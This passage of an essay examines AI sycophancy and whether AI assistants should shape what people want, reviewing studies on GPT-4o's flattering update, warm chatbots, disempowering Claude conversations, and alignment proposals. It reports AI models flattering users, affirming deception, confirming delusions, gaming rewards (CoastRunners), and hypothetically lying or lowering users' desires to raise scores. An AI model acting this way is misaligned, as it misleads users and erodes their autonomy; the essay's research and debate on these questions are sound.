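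Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' concerns. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and by Monday was restoring the old version. In its first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

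So users' approval helped get a model released, and its makers soon decided the model was bad for users. We don't know whether the users would eventually have agreed. Some might have tired of the praise after a month, and others might have kept enjoying it.

### Advice that takes your side

Milder flattery is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed what people had done 49% more often, even when it involved deception or breaking the law. In one case The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up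 and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

In three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Yet they trusted that AI more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view.

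If Ana shouts at her sister and a chatbot tells her she was right to, she may settle for a moment of feeling good and lose a good relationship. But the experiments measured what people intended to do about a conflict, not what happened to the relationship, and some people who don't apologise did nothing wrong.

The measured effect of sycophancy also depends on what it is compared with. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives and took no side. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict with one or the other, those who used the sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more or find it harder to see that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other. But some of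 the harm that other studies attribute to flattery may come from not being challenged.

Telling people that an AI is flattering them may not protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed people's opinions of the chatbot more than they changed its effect on whether people thought they were in the right and whether they meant to repair a conflict.

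### Wanting the truth and preferring agreement

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people said what they wanted from AI and mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Naveed and Fain asked whether people would still like truthful answers when they got them.

Researchers gave the same model four sets of instructions: to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, to be strongly sycophantic, or to behave as usual. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers to factual questions, the accurate version got 81.9% right, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the four versions, and another 198 got feedback from one of them on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less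 satisfying than the other three.

This resembles the gap between the cello Ana says she wants and the videos she watches. But people can value the truth and dislike how they hear it, and the accurate version was instructed to point out problems in their reasoning. Compared with people who used the ordinary version, they also didn't write measurably better emails or change their opinions more often, though they were more likely to lose some confidence in those opinions. Only about 50 people used each version in each study, so the studies could easily have missed small benefits.

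Neither sycophantic version got higher ratings than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test. People may like some agreement without wanting more of it.

### What flattery does to other company

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled AIs. One was sycophantic, one was neutral and one questioned what they said. When asked which AI they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

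Those people tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. So they may have knowingly chosen sympathy over advice, which can be a reasonable choice for someone with a problem. They had also exchanged only three messages with each AI, so they had little to base their choice on.

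The other 227 people turned down the flattering AI. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. If a company gave everybody the system that most people chose, these 227 would get one they had rejected. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly says that no single default can suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Over three weeks, those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The researchers chose situations where people might be acting unwisely, so flattery was more likely to do harm than in an ordinary week.

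People who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it, found it more helpful and were in a better mood after talking to it than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their offline social lives, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70. They spent just as much time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

The researchers think that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People who talked to the neutral AI rated other humans 0.56 points higher than the AI at understanding them. With the sycophantic AI, this gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop, because the researchers could randomise which AI people talked to but not how understood they felt. The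 drop was also small, and was one of many outcomes the researchers measured.

Suppose Ana's friends are as kind as ever, but she finds them hard work after using a chatbot that agrees with everything she says. On an objective list theory, her friendships are worth as much as before but she appreciates them less, so she is closer to wanting them too little. A hedonist would say that if she enjoys her friends' company less, it is worth less to her. She has lost something on both views, but only the first implies that she is mistaken about what her friendships are worth.

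A shorter experiment suggests that flattery could also affect her forecasts. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem, and felt less need to discuss it further. The effects were small. Nobody went on to have the conversation they had forecast, so we can't tell whether their new forecasts were too pessimistic, as the Chicago commuters' were about strangers, or their earlier ones had been too optimistic.

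### Four weeks with a friendly AI

A rating after one conversation can't show how people will feel once the novelty has worn off. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined this in two randomised trials with 3,534 adults in Britain. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

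The researchers used a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations. Adding it made the AI more *relationship-seeking*, so it joked, expressed emotions, talked about itself and took a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the AI cold and formal. They randomly assigned each person one of five strengths from −1 to 1, where 0 left the model unchanged. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave half of them an AI that remembered earlier conversations.

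After each conversation, people rated how engaging the AI was from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. The warm versions' ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while the cold versions' rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

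Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether people would go on wanting the warm AI as they came to like it less, as addicts can with drugs. They measured wanting in several ways:

- Each week, people said how sad they were that their conversations were finished. Those with a warm AI averaged 6 points higher out of 100, and their sadness also grew faster, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the AI.
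- Before and after the month, people said how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI in future. Those with a warm AI ended about 6 points higher than those with a cold one, after allowing for where they had started.
- At the end, people could say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned them no extra pay, and 44% did it.

Sadness is an indirect measure of wanting, since someone can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting to book another. Saying goodbye is closer to the experiments in which mice worked for a sweet reward, because it required something of people. The warm and cold versions didn't reliably differ overall on that measure, partly because many people with the coldest AI said goodbye too. I think the intention to seek companionship is the best evidence that people wanted more, though we don't know how many acted on it.

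Liking and wanting moved in the same direction for most people, but 23% grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the AI less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. Their main classification was based only on the direction of each change, so it could include people whose feelings had hardly changed.

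The month with a warm AI had no discernible effect on psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with standard questions about anxiety, depression, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Compared with a cold AI, the estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, and the margins of error ruled out effects much above 0.1. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm AI, but this benefit shrank over the month.

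If we judge only by these health measures, a warm AI was worth about as much to people as a cold one. People wanted the warm one more, so by that standard they wanted it too much relative to the cold one, as Ana might with her videos. But neither AI was clearly better, so this finding gives little support to the claim that people want better goods too little. A hedonist could add that the warm AI was somewhat better because it was more pleasant to talk to.

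### Why moderate warmth won

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a strength of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version, at 1, less. Its replies were still coherent, so incoherence doesn't explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues suggest that it made people uneasy by gushing and claiming experiences a machine can't have had, much as a robot can be unsettling when it looks almost human.

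This limits how far training on approval would go, but the limit isn't very reassuring. A developer who kept making its AI warmer until ratings stopped rising would end up near 0.5, where people also became most attached. That is warmer than the median model released in 2025, which Kirk and colleagues put at about 0.28 on the same scale. The model in the trials also became more sycophantic as it got warmer. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so the trials can't fully separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy.

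An average for the general public can hide people who benefit. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and some in which they seemed to ease suicidal thoughts. Someone with nobody to talk to gives up no better conversation by talking to an AI, and a trial in which most people had friends provides little evidence about her. Still, being able to discuss personal problems every day didn't help the average participant. People who did so ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparing them with people who had a single session suggests that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random.

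### What a thumbs-up can't tell us

In experiments, researchers choose whom people talk to and often what they talk about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead someone to believe false things, make value judgments that weren't really her own, or act against her values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed people's theories that colleagues or the government were watching them. In others, it told people that their partners were abusive and that they must leave, or it wrote their romantic messages word for word and told them when to send them.

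One AI model removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Another then rated each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic was mild and confirming a delusion was severe. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreeing.

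About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false beliefs, and the other two kinds of severe risk were rarer. When moderate risks are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of false beliefs at this rate, though the rate for chatbots other than Claude may be higher or lower.

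The researchers could seldom see what happened next. About 0.05% of conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 0.02% contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back regretting it and said "it wasn't me". Others may have felt the same regret without telling Claude.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because people don't regret a false belief while they still hold it.

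The ratings don't show that people prefer these conversations to healthier ones, because the people who gave them never saw the healthier reply. Suppose 80% of the risky conversations got a thumbs-up, compared with 70% of all conversations. People in the risky ones may have been in distress and grateful to anyone who listened. If Claude had helped them work out for themselves what they wanted, perhaps 90% would have approved. The pattern held in every domain, so the choice of topic doesn't explain it, but the people in the risky conversations could still have differed from other users. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so someone might have been thanking Claude for a part that wasn't risky.

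The researchers also tested which replies a reward model would favour. They had Claude write 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each, and let the reward model pick from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering replies among its picks didn't change much as the samples grew, so the model neither rewarded nor discouraged disempowerment. Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may be why it didn't reward disempowerment the way users' thumbs ratings seemed to.

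### Flattery and the better good

Ana could want the cello exactly as much as it is worth and still enjoy being told that she is right. She could also rate a false answer highly because she had no way of knowing it was false. An AI trained on her ratings might then flatter and mislead her, even though she didn't want too little of anything. Most of the evidence from these studies is about flattery and misleading answers of this kind.

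People's ratings would support the undervaluation claim only if they favoured a lesser good over a better one. If most raters prefer, of the two replies to Ana's question about practising tonight, the one that says she has earned a rest, we still need to know what ten minutes of scales would have been worth to people like her. None of these experiments measured anything similar, because they compared ways of talking to people rather than ways people might spend their evenings.

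Research on students is a little more relevant, since learning is a good that takes effort. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* reports that students who saw their AI as more sycophantic managed their own learning less well, depended on the AI more and had less autonomy. Students who saw it as challenging them intellectually showed the opposite pattern. But this is a correlation, and students who want an easy time may steer their AI towards agreeing with them.

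If people do undervalue goods like the cello, training on approval could make the error much more harmful. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the reply that tells Ana to rest and 45% prefer the one that suggests ten minutes of scales. The usual formula scores the first reply about 0.2 points higher. An AI that always picked the higher-scoring reply would tell her to rest every evening, although nearly half the raters preferred the suggestion to practise.

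## What AI could aim at instead, and the danger of paternalism

An assistant trained on approval may tell Ana to rest every evening, so its developers have reason to give it a different aim. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possible aims. Suppose Ana has a cello lesson on Thursday, and on Tuesday she asks her assistant for something good to watch. Its response depends on the aim its developers chose.

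| What the AI follows | Meaning | What it might do on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Play a highly rated film that lasts three hours |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by it | Play something short, because she is tired and has work tomorrow |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Play the kind of video she usually watches for longest |
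| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Suggest ten minutes of practice, if it predicts she would want that |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Steer her towards practice, even if she would never come to want it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | Perhaps mention Thursday's lesson once, then play a video |

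An AI that follows instructions literally can fail to do what people meant. In a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, an AI trained to score as many points as possible went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. A system that understood people's intentions would avoid this, but people can also intend things that are bad for them.

Revealed preferences have the faults described in earlier sections, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that they aren't enough. Gabriel adds that they come only from choices people really face, so they provide little evidence about emergencies. These preferences also include people's wishes about how others should live.

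Aiming at informed preferences would correct many mistakes. But Gabriel notes that, on Hume's view, someone can have all the facts, reason well and still want something harmful. Some philosophers reply that it is irrational to spend one's life counting blades of grass, however well informed one is. But they disagree about which other aims are irrational, so their view would give a developer little guidance.

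People disagree less about interests such as health, education and friendship. But stealing might be in Ana's interest, and her assistant still shouldn't help her do it. Gabriel therefore prefers that AI aim at values, which can combine her instructions with limits on what the assistant may do. That leaves open whose values to use. He thinks the task is to find a fair way to choose principles when people disagree, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it in.

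If Ana wants too little, an assistant that follows her instructions, intentions or revealed preferences will leave her as she is. The other aims could correct this, but only if somebody estimates what she would want or ought to have, and the estimate could be wrong.

### What people would want if they knew more

The most ambitious proposal based on informed preferences involves an AI far more powerful than Ana's assistant. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, and he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI apply the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, and it would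 act where those wishes agree.

He names three things that should make the AI more cautious:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person now. Ana would readily agree that ten minutes of practice will make Thursday less embarrassing. She might need years of lessons to understand what a cellist hears in the Bach suites.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the conclusion is. If Ana could as easily end up loving poker as the cello, there is no single answer for the AI to act on.
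- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Ana would wish she had practised if she watched videos, and wish she had watched videos if she practised.

Distance and spread should weaken the instruction "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. An AI built this way would be better at protecting goods people might later miss than at getting them to want more, so it would do least about the goods they find hardest to imagine.

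It would probably leave Ana's evenings alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, describes an AI that prevents disasters nearly everyone would want to avoid but doesn't interfere with pizza toppings, because people would go on disagreeing about them. A strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so agreement isn't decided by a simple majority vote.

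The proposal is attractive largely because it doesn't fix today's values in place. In an example on Arbital, the ancient Greeks program a superintelligent AI to pursue glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to ask it what they would want if they understood more. But this assumes that a better-informed Greek would still be a guide to what the original Greek wanted, and the same doubt applies to the ideal adviser. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid, and it is hard to say that the hunter-gatherer secretly wanted to solve the puzzle.

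Even supporters don't suggest trying this with the first very capable AI, and Arbital describes it as far too difficult to attempt that early. Yudkowsky's advice for ordinary helpers is much more modest. He says a friend should act on a guess about what Fred would want only if Fred would readily agree, because people guess badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him.

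### Standards for a good assistant

Developers could instead ask how a good assistant behaves, without first deciding what is good for Ana. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers partly do this already. A company that pays people to compare a chatbot's answers usually asks them which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would enjoy more, so their ratings are evidence about what counts as a good answer.

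On their account, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It gives the person's values more weight than a passing request and lets those values change, for example when someone practises an art to learn to appreciate it. This approach suits Ana, whose assistant could remind her why she booked the lesson, tell her honestly what the first year is like, and leave the decision to her.

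Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such standards for each role an AI plays. If nobody has negotiated them, a developer could use the standards that people would probably have agreed on. No agreement is necessary where one person's use of AI hardly affects others, so Ana's assistant can help her with the cello or with short videos before society settles which is better.

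For now, companies mostly write these standards themselves. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells it not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. The constitution accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want a programming lesson. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models not to flatter people or to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. These seem like good rules, but models may not follow them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

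Reflective endorsement is also hard to check. The chatbot has to predict what Ana would endorse, and she may not reflect on her evenings for years.

### Asking which values are wiser

Another approach is to ask people about their values and build those into the AI. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only means to something else. They tested a procedure with 500 Americans, using divisive questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as one seeking advice about abortion.

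A chatbot asked each participant what should matter in the AI's answer and summarised their response as a value. Participants then read about someone who had moved from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a network that linked less wise values to wiser ones, and the best-supported values would guide the AI's answer. About 89 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion themselves, often ranked highest, even though nobody had chosen experts in advance.

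This resembles Mill's panel of judges, except that people judge a change in values instead of comparing two pleasures. An interviewer might find that Ana noticed herself getting better at something on her best evenings and only wanted to switch off on the others. Most participants would probably say that someone who went from caring about switching off to caring about getting better at something had become wiser. They might be right, or they might be choosing the answer that sounds better.

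Edelman and colleagues later proposed "thick models of value", which would record why people want things as well as what they choose. In their example, when someone asks an assistant about health, it checks whether the person cares about living as long as possible or about feeling lively now. A record of choices can't show which of these matters to the person, or whether someone who puts work before her friends is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Edelman and colleagues compare such models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without prescribing what people say.

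A grammar for values is bound to be more controversial, because someone has to decide that wanting company is a value and wanting to scroll is an addiction. That distinction is hard to apply to Ana, who uses her app partly for company. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Consent, and the helpful lie

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) think that developers have concentrated too much on preventing harm. They compare this to psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century studying illness before paying much attention to what makes life go well. They want AI to actively support human flourishing, with each person deciding what flourishing means for them.

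They recognise the danger of paternalism, which is overriding or steering a person's choice for her own good. In response, they distinguish guidance a person has consented to from "technocratic imposition". If Ana asks her assistant to hold her to her plan to practise, she has authorised it to resist what she asks for on Tuesday. A company that decides its users should practise more is imposing a goal on them. Someone who only wants an assistant that does as she says should be able to have one.

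Requiring consent protects Ana, but it does little for Marta, who sincerely thinks the cello is gloomy and won't ask for help to want it more. The people who have lost the most desire for a good are the least likely to agree to let anyone restore it.

A company might then be tempted to help people without asking them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) explains why an AI scored on good outcomes would learn to lie. Overconfidence often helps people persist, so exaggerating would raise the AI's score.

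In Ana's case, trying the cello is worth about 3.3 to her, against 2 for her videos, but she wants it so weakly that she will try only if she thinks her chance of success is at least two in three. Her real chance is one in three. If the assistant tells her it is 70 percent, she signs up and gains 1.3 on average. But if the assistant has misjudged her, and playing well would be worth only 5 to her instead of 10, then trying is worth about 1.7 and the lie leaves her 0.3 worse off on average. She would have no way of catching the mistake, because the assistant has falsified the figure she needed to check it.

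Kazeev and Phan therefore make competence the goal and treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints on how the AI may pursue it. Making honesty a constraint prevents the AI from giving up a little of it for a large benefit, as it could if honesty were one of several goals. They describe flattery and benevolent deception as mirror images, since one deceives people to win their approval and the other to improve their lives.

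I think they are right about this, but their proposal leaves some room for steering, because an AI could still choose what to emphasise and when, as an honest doctor does. "One in three learners gets there" and "two in three give up" are both true, and Ana might respond very differently to them. The proposal also doesn't prescribe what Ana should want, because her own goals determine what counts as competent help.

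Kazeev and Phan also doubt that negotiation is enough, since people with bad values may agree on bad rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that somebody still has to decide what the constraints require. For instance, Kazeev and Phan would let an AI obey a law that requires it to omit information, as long as it discloses the omission where it can, but not a law that requires it to assert falsehoods. That distinction seems sensible, but people would need to debate it.

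### Making people easier to satisfy

An AI that can raise Ana's desires can also lower them. Suppose developers score her assistant on how satisfied she is with her evenings a year from now. If it helps her learn the cello, the expected score is 3.3. If it persuades her that the cello is gloomy, she stops longing to play, enjoys her videos without regret and rates her evenings a 4. The second plan scores higher, even though it lowers Ana's desires as poverty lowered Marta's.

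In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled this problem mathematically, allowing the AI's actions to change the preferences that determine its reward. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) explains that each familiar training method favours a person's preferences at a different moment. Copying her behaviour favours the preferences she had at the start, training on her ratings favours those she has afterwards, and maximising engagement favours whatever she wants right now.

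Carroll and colleagues considered a very cautious rule that allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference Ana might have. The rule would stop the assistant from talking her out of the cello, because the Ana who longs to play would object. But it might also stop the assistant from helping her learn, because an Ana who had come to love poker would regret the evenings wasted on the cello. Kanwal and Tran point out that doing nothing always passes, so a system that followed the rule would often do nothing.

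The same incentive can arise without any attempt to change tastes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that earns reward for carrying out a person's requests over many days, which would give it an incentive to get her to make easy requests. It can always find Ana another video, but learning the cello takes years and she may give up. They suggest having the assistant rank outcomes only when the sequence of requests is the same. It would then try to do whatever Ana asked, but have no reason to prefer one request over another. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably in a large system, though an AI that only does one limited task doesn't need it.

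Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how far an AI may change what people want. Let g(t) be the gap in week t between what Ana wants with the assistant and what she would have wanted under some baseline, such as having no assistant. They propose two limits:

g(t) ≤ m for every t, and g(0) + g(1) + … + g(T) ≤ B.

Suppose we measure Ana's wants by the ratio of her desire for the cello to her desire for videos, which would have stayed at 1.5 without the assistant. The assistant raises it to 2 in the first week and keeps it there, so the gap is 0.5 every week. If B is 5, the gaps add up to the limit after ten weeks and exceed it in the eleventh, though the assistant has changed nothing since the first. Kanwal and Tran intend the other limit, m, to slow change down, but as written it caps the size of the gap. If m were 0.5, the assistant could never raise Ana's ratio above 2, however gradually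 it went and however much she welcomed the change.

These limits would protect Ana from an assistant that aimed to make her easier to please, but they would also restrict one that was helping her towards a ratio of 5, which is what the goods are worth to her in the example. Much therefore depends on the baseline, which in education, Kanwal and Tran say, might be a human tutor. If a good cello teacher would also have raised Ana's ratio to 2, the gap is zero and the assistant has done nothing wrong. Choosing the baseline means deciding which influences on a person are acceptable, and Kanwal and Tran leave that decision open.

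They add that a person should be able to endorse the result afterwards, that the AI shouldn't worsen her factual errors, and that it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The last condition seems especially useful, because it protects Ana even if the assistant is wrong about what is good for her.

### Lewis's warning about shaping other people

Lewis thought that people want too little, but he was also alarmed by anyone who tried to redesign their wants. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. He imagined "Conditioners" who could choose the values of later generations. A generation shaped so completely would be no freer, and it would be weaker than the one that shaped it.

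Lewis contrasted this with an older kind of education, in which teachers passed on values that they themselves lived by and answered to. He compared these teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. This helps explain why Lewis did not object to the master who chose Greek for the schoolboy. The master presumably loved Greek, and the boy could grow up to judge him.

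An AI company that decided its users should want better things would have to ask which of these it resembled. It might sincerely value music, but it also needs people to keep paying. A company with hundreds of millions of users could also push them all in the same direction, whereas a bad schoolmaster misleads only a few dozen boys.

Lewis went further and thought the Conditioners would step outside morality altogether, because they would regard all values as something to manufacture. They would have no reason to choose one set over another, and would end up obeying their own impulses. Carlsmith doubts this in an essay on the book and AI. Someone can believe that her values came only from evolution and her upbringing, and still care about kindness and about how she influences others, and refuse to manipulate them. I think Carlsmith is right, but this makes the warning more relevant, because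 even kind people could do harm by shaping others' values if they were mistaken.

A defender of more active AI can reply that leaving people alone isn't neutral. Short-video companies already influence what Ana wants, and an assistant that never mentions the cello leaves that influence unopposed. This is a fair argument against staying silent, but it doesn't justify deceiving her or overriding a considered refusal, because other companies' influence over her gives the assistant no right to exert the same kind.

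### If the options are beyond us

All these proposals assume that people can give an AI some useful guidance. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts that this would be true of an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. He imagines memoirs by humans who serve ants as faithfully as they can:

- In one, they build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, and are helpless when a disease arrives that nobody told them to study.
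- In another, they may only give the ants information. They can tell them where food is, but can't explain infection, and the colonies die.
- Elsewhere they treat the ant hill as sacred. They colonise the galaxy to keep it safe, but never ask whether the ants might have liked to travel.
- Finally, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do. It sends some of them off at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster.

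Conitzer wonders whether the council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant. The council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure instead, but it would then be following its own view of what is good for them. The ants on their sacred hill are safe and content, though Lewis might have called them far too easily pleased. As with Bostrom's utopia, if the best goods are ones we couldn't comprehend, people may want far too little and be unable to tell an AI to do anything about it.

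The argument applies only to AI of that kind. Conitzer thinks many researchers have something milder in mind, such as an AI that is far better than people at some things but not at others. With enough time and help, people could still usefully judge what such a system proposed. Ana's assistant doesn't need a council, because many people understand the cello.

### Three smaller steps

An assistant could help Ana in several ways without a theory of what is good for her. The simplest is to ask a follow-up question. When she requests something to watch, it could ask whether she wants to unwind or is putting off her practice. This takes her a few seconds and helps when she has asked only for a means to what she wants. But Marta would say that she has never cared for the cello, and the monk would say that he is happy where he is. The wording of a question can also lead people to an answer, and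 nobody wants to justify every video. The assistant could ask once, neutrally, and drop the subject for a month if Ana shows no interest.

Offering a trial does more for people who don't know what they are missing. Marta could borrow a cello for a fortnight, and the monk could spend a week in a kitchen. They would find out for themselves whether the good is better, so the assistant wouldn't need to persuade them. It would still have to choose which goods to offer, though, and a company could use trials to sell things. Trials also favour goods that are pleasant at once. More people would carry on after a free evening of poker than after a first cello lesson, so whether they carry on is a poor test by itself. It would be better to ask them some weeks later, when they are neither bored by scales nor in the middle of a game, whether they are glad they tried it and would like more.

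Helping people keep commitments suits someone like Ana, who already knows what she wants to do. On Sunday she could ask the assistant to block her video app on Tuesday until she has practised for ten minutes. The assistant would enforce one of her choices over another, but at her request, which makes the block much easier to defend than one the company thought of. This approach would not help Marta or the monk, who have no plan to keep.

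The terms of the commitment matter, because on a bad Tuesday Ana may be right not to practise. The assistant could let her cancel after a ten-minute wait, which would stop her from giving in to a passing urge but not from changing her mind. It should also let the arrangement lapse after a month unless she renews it, preferably on an evening when she is neither tired nor unusually motivated.
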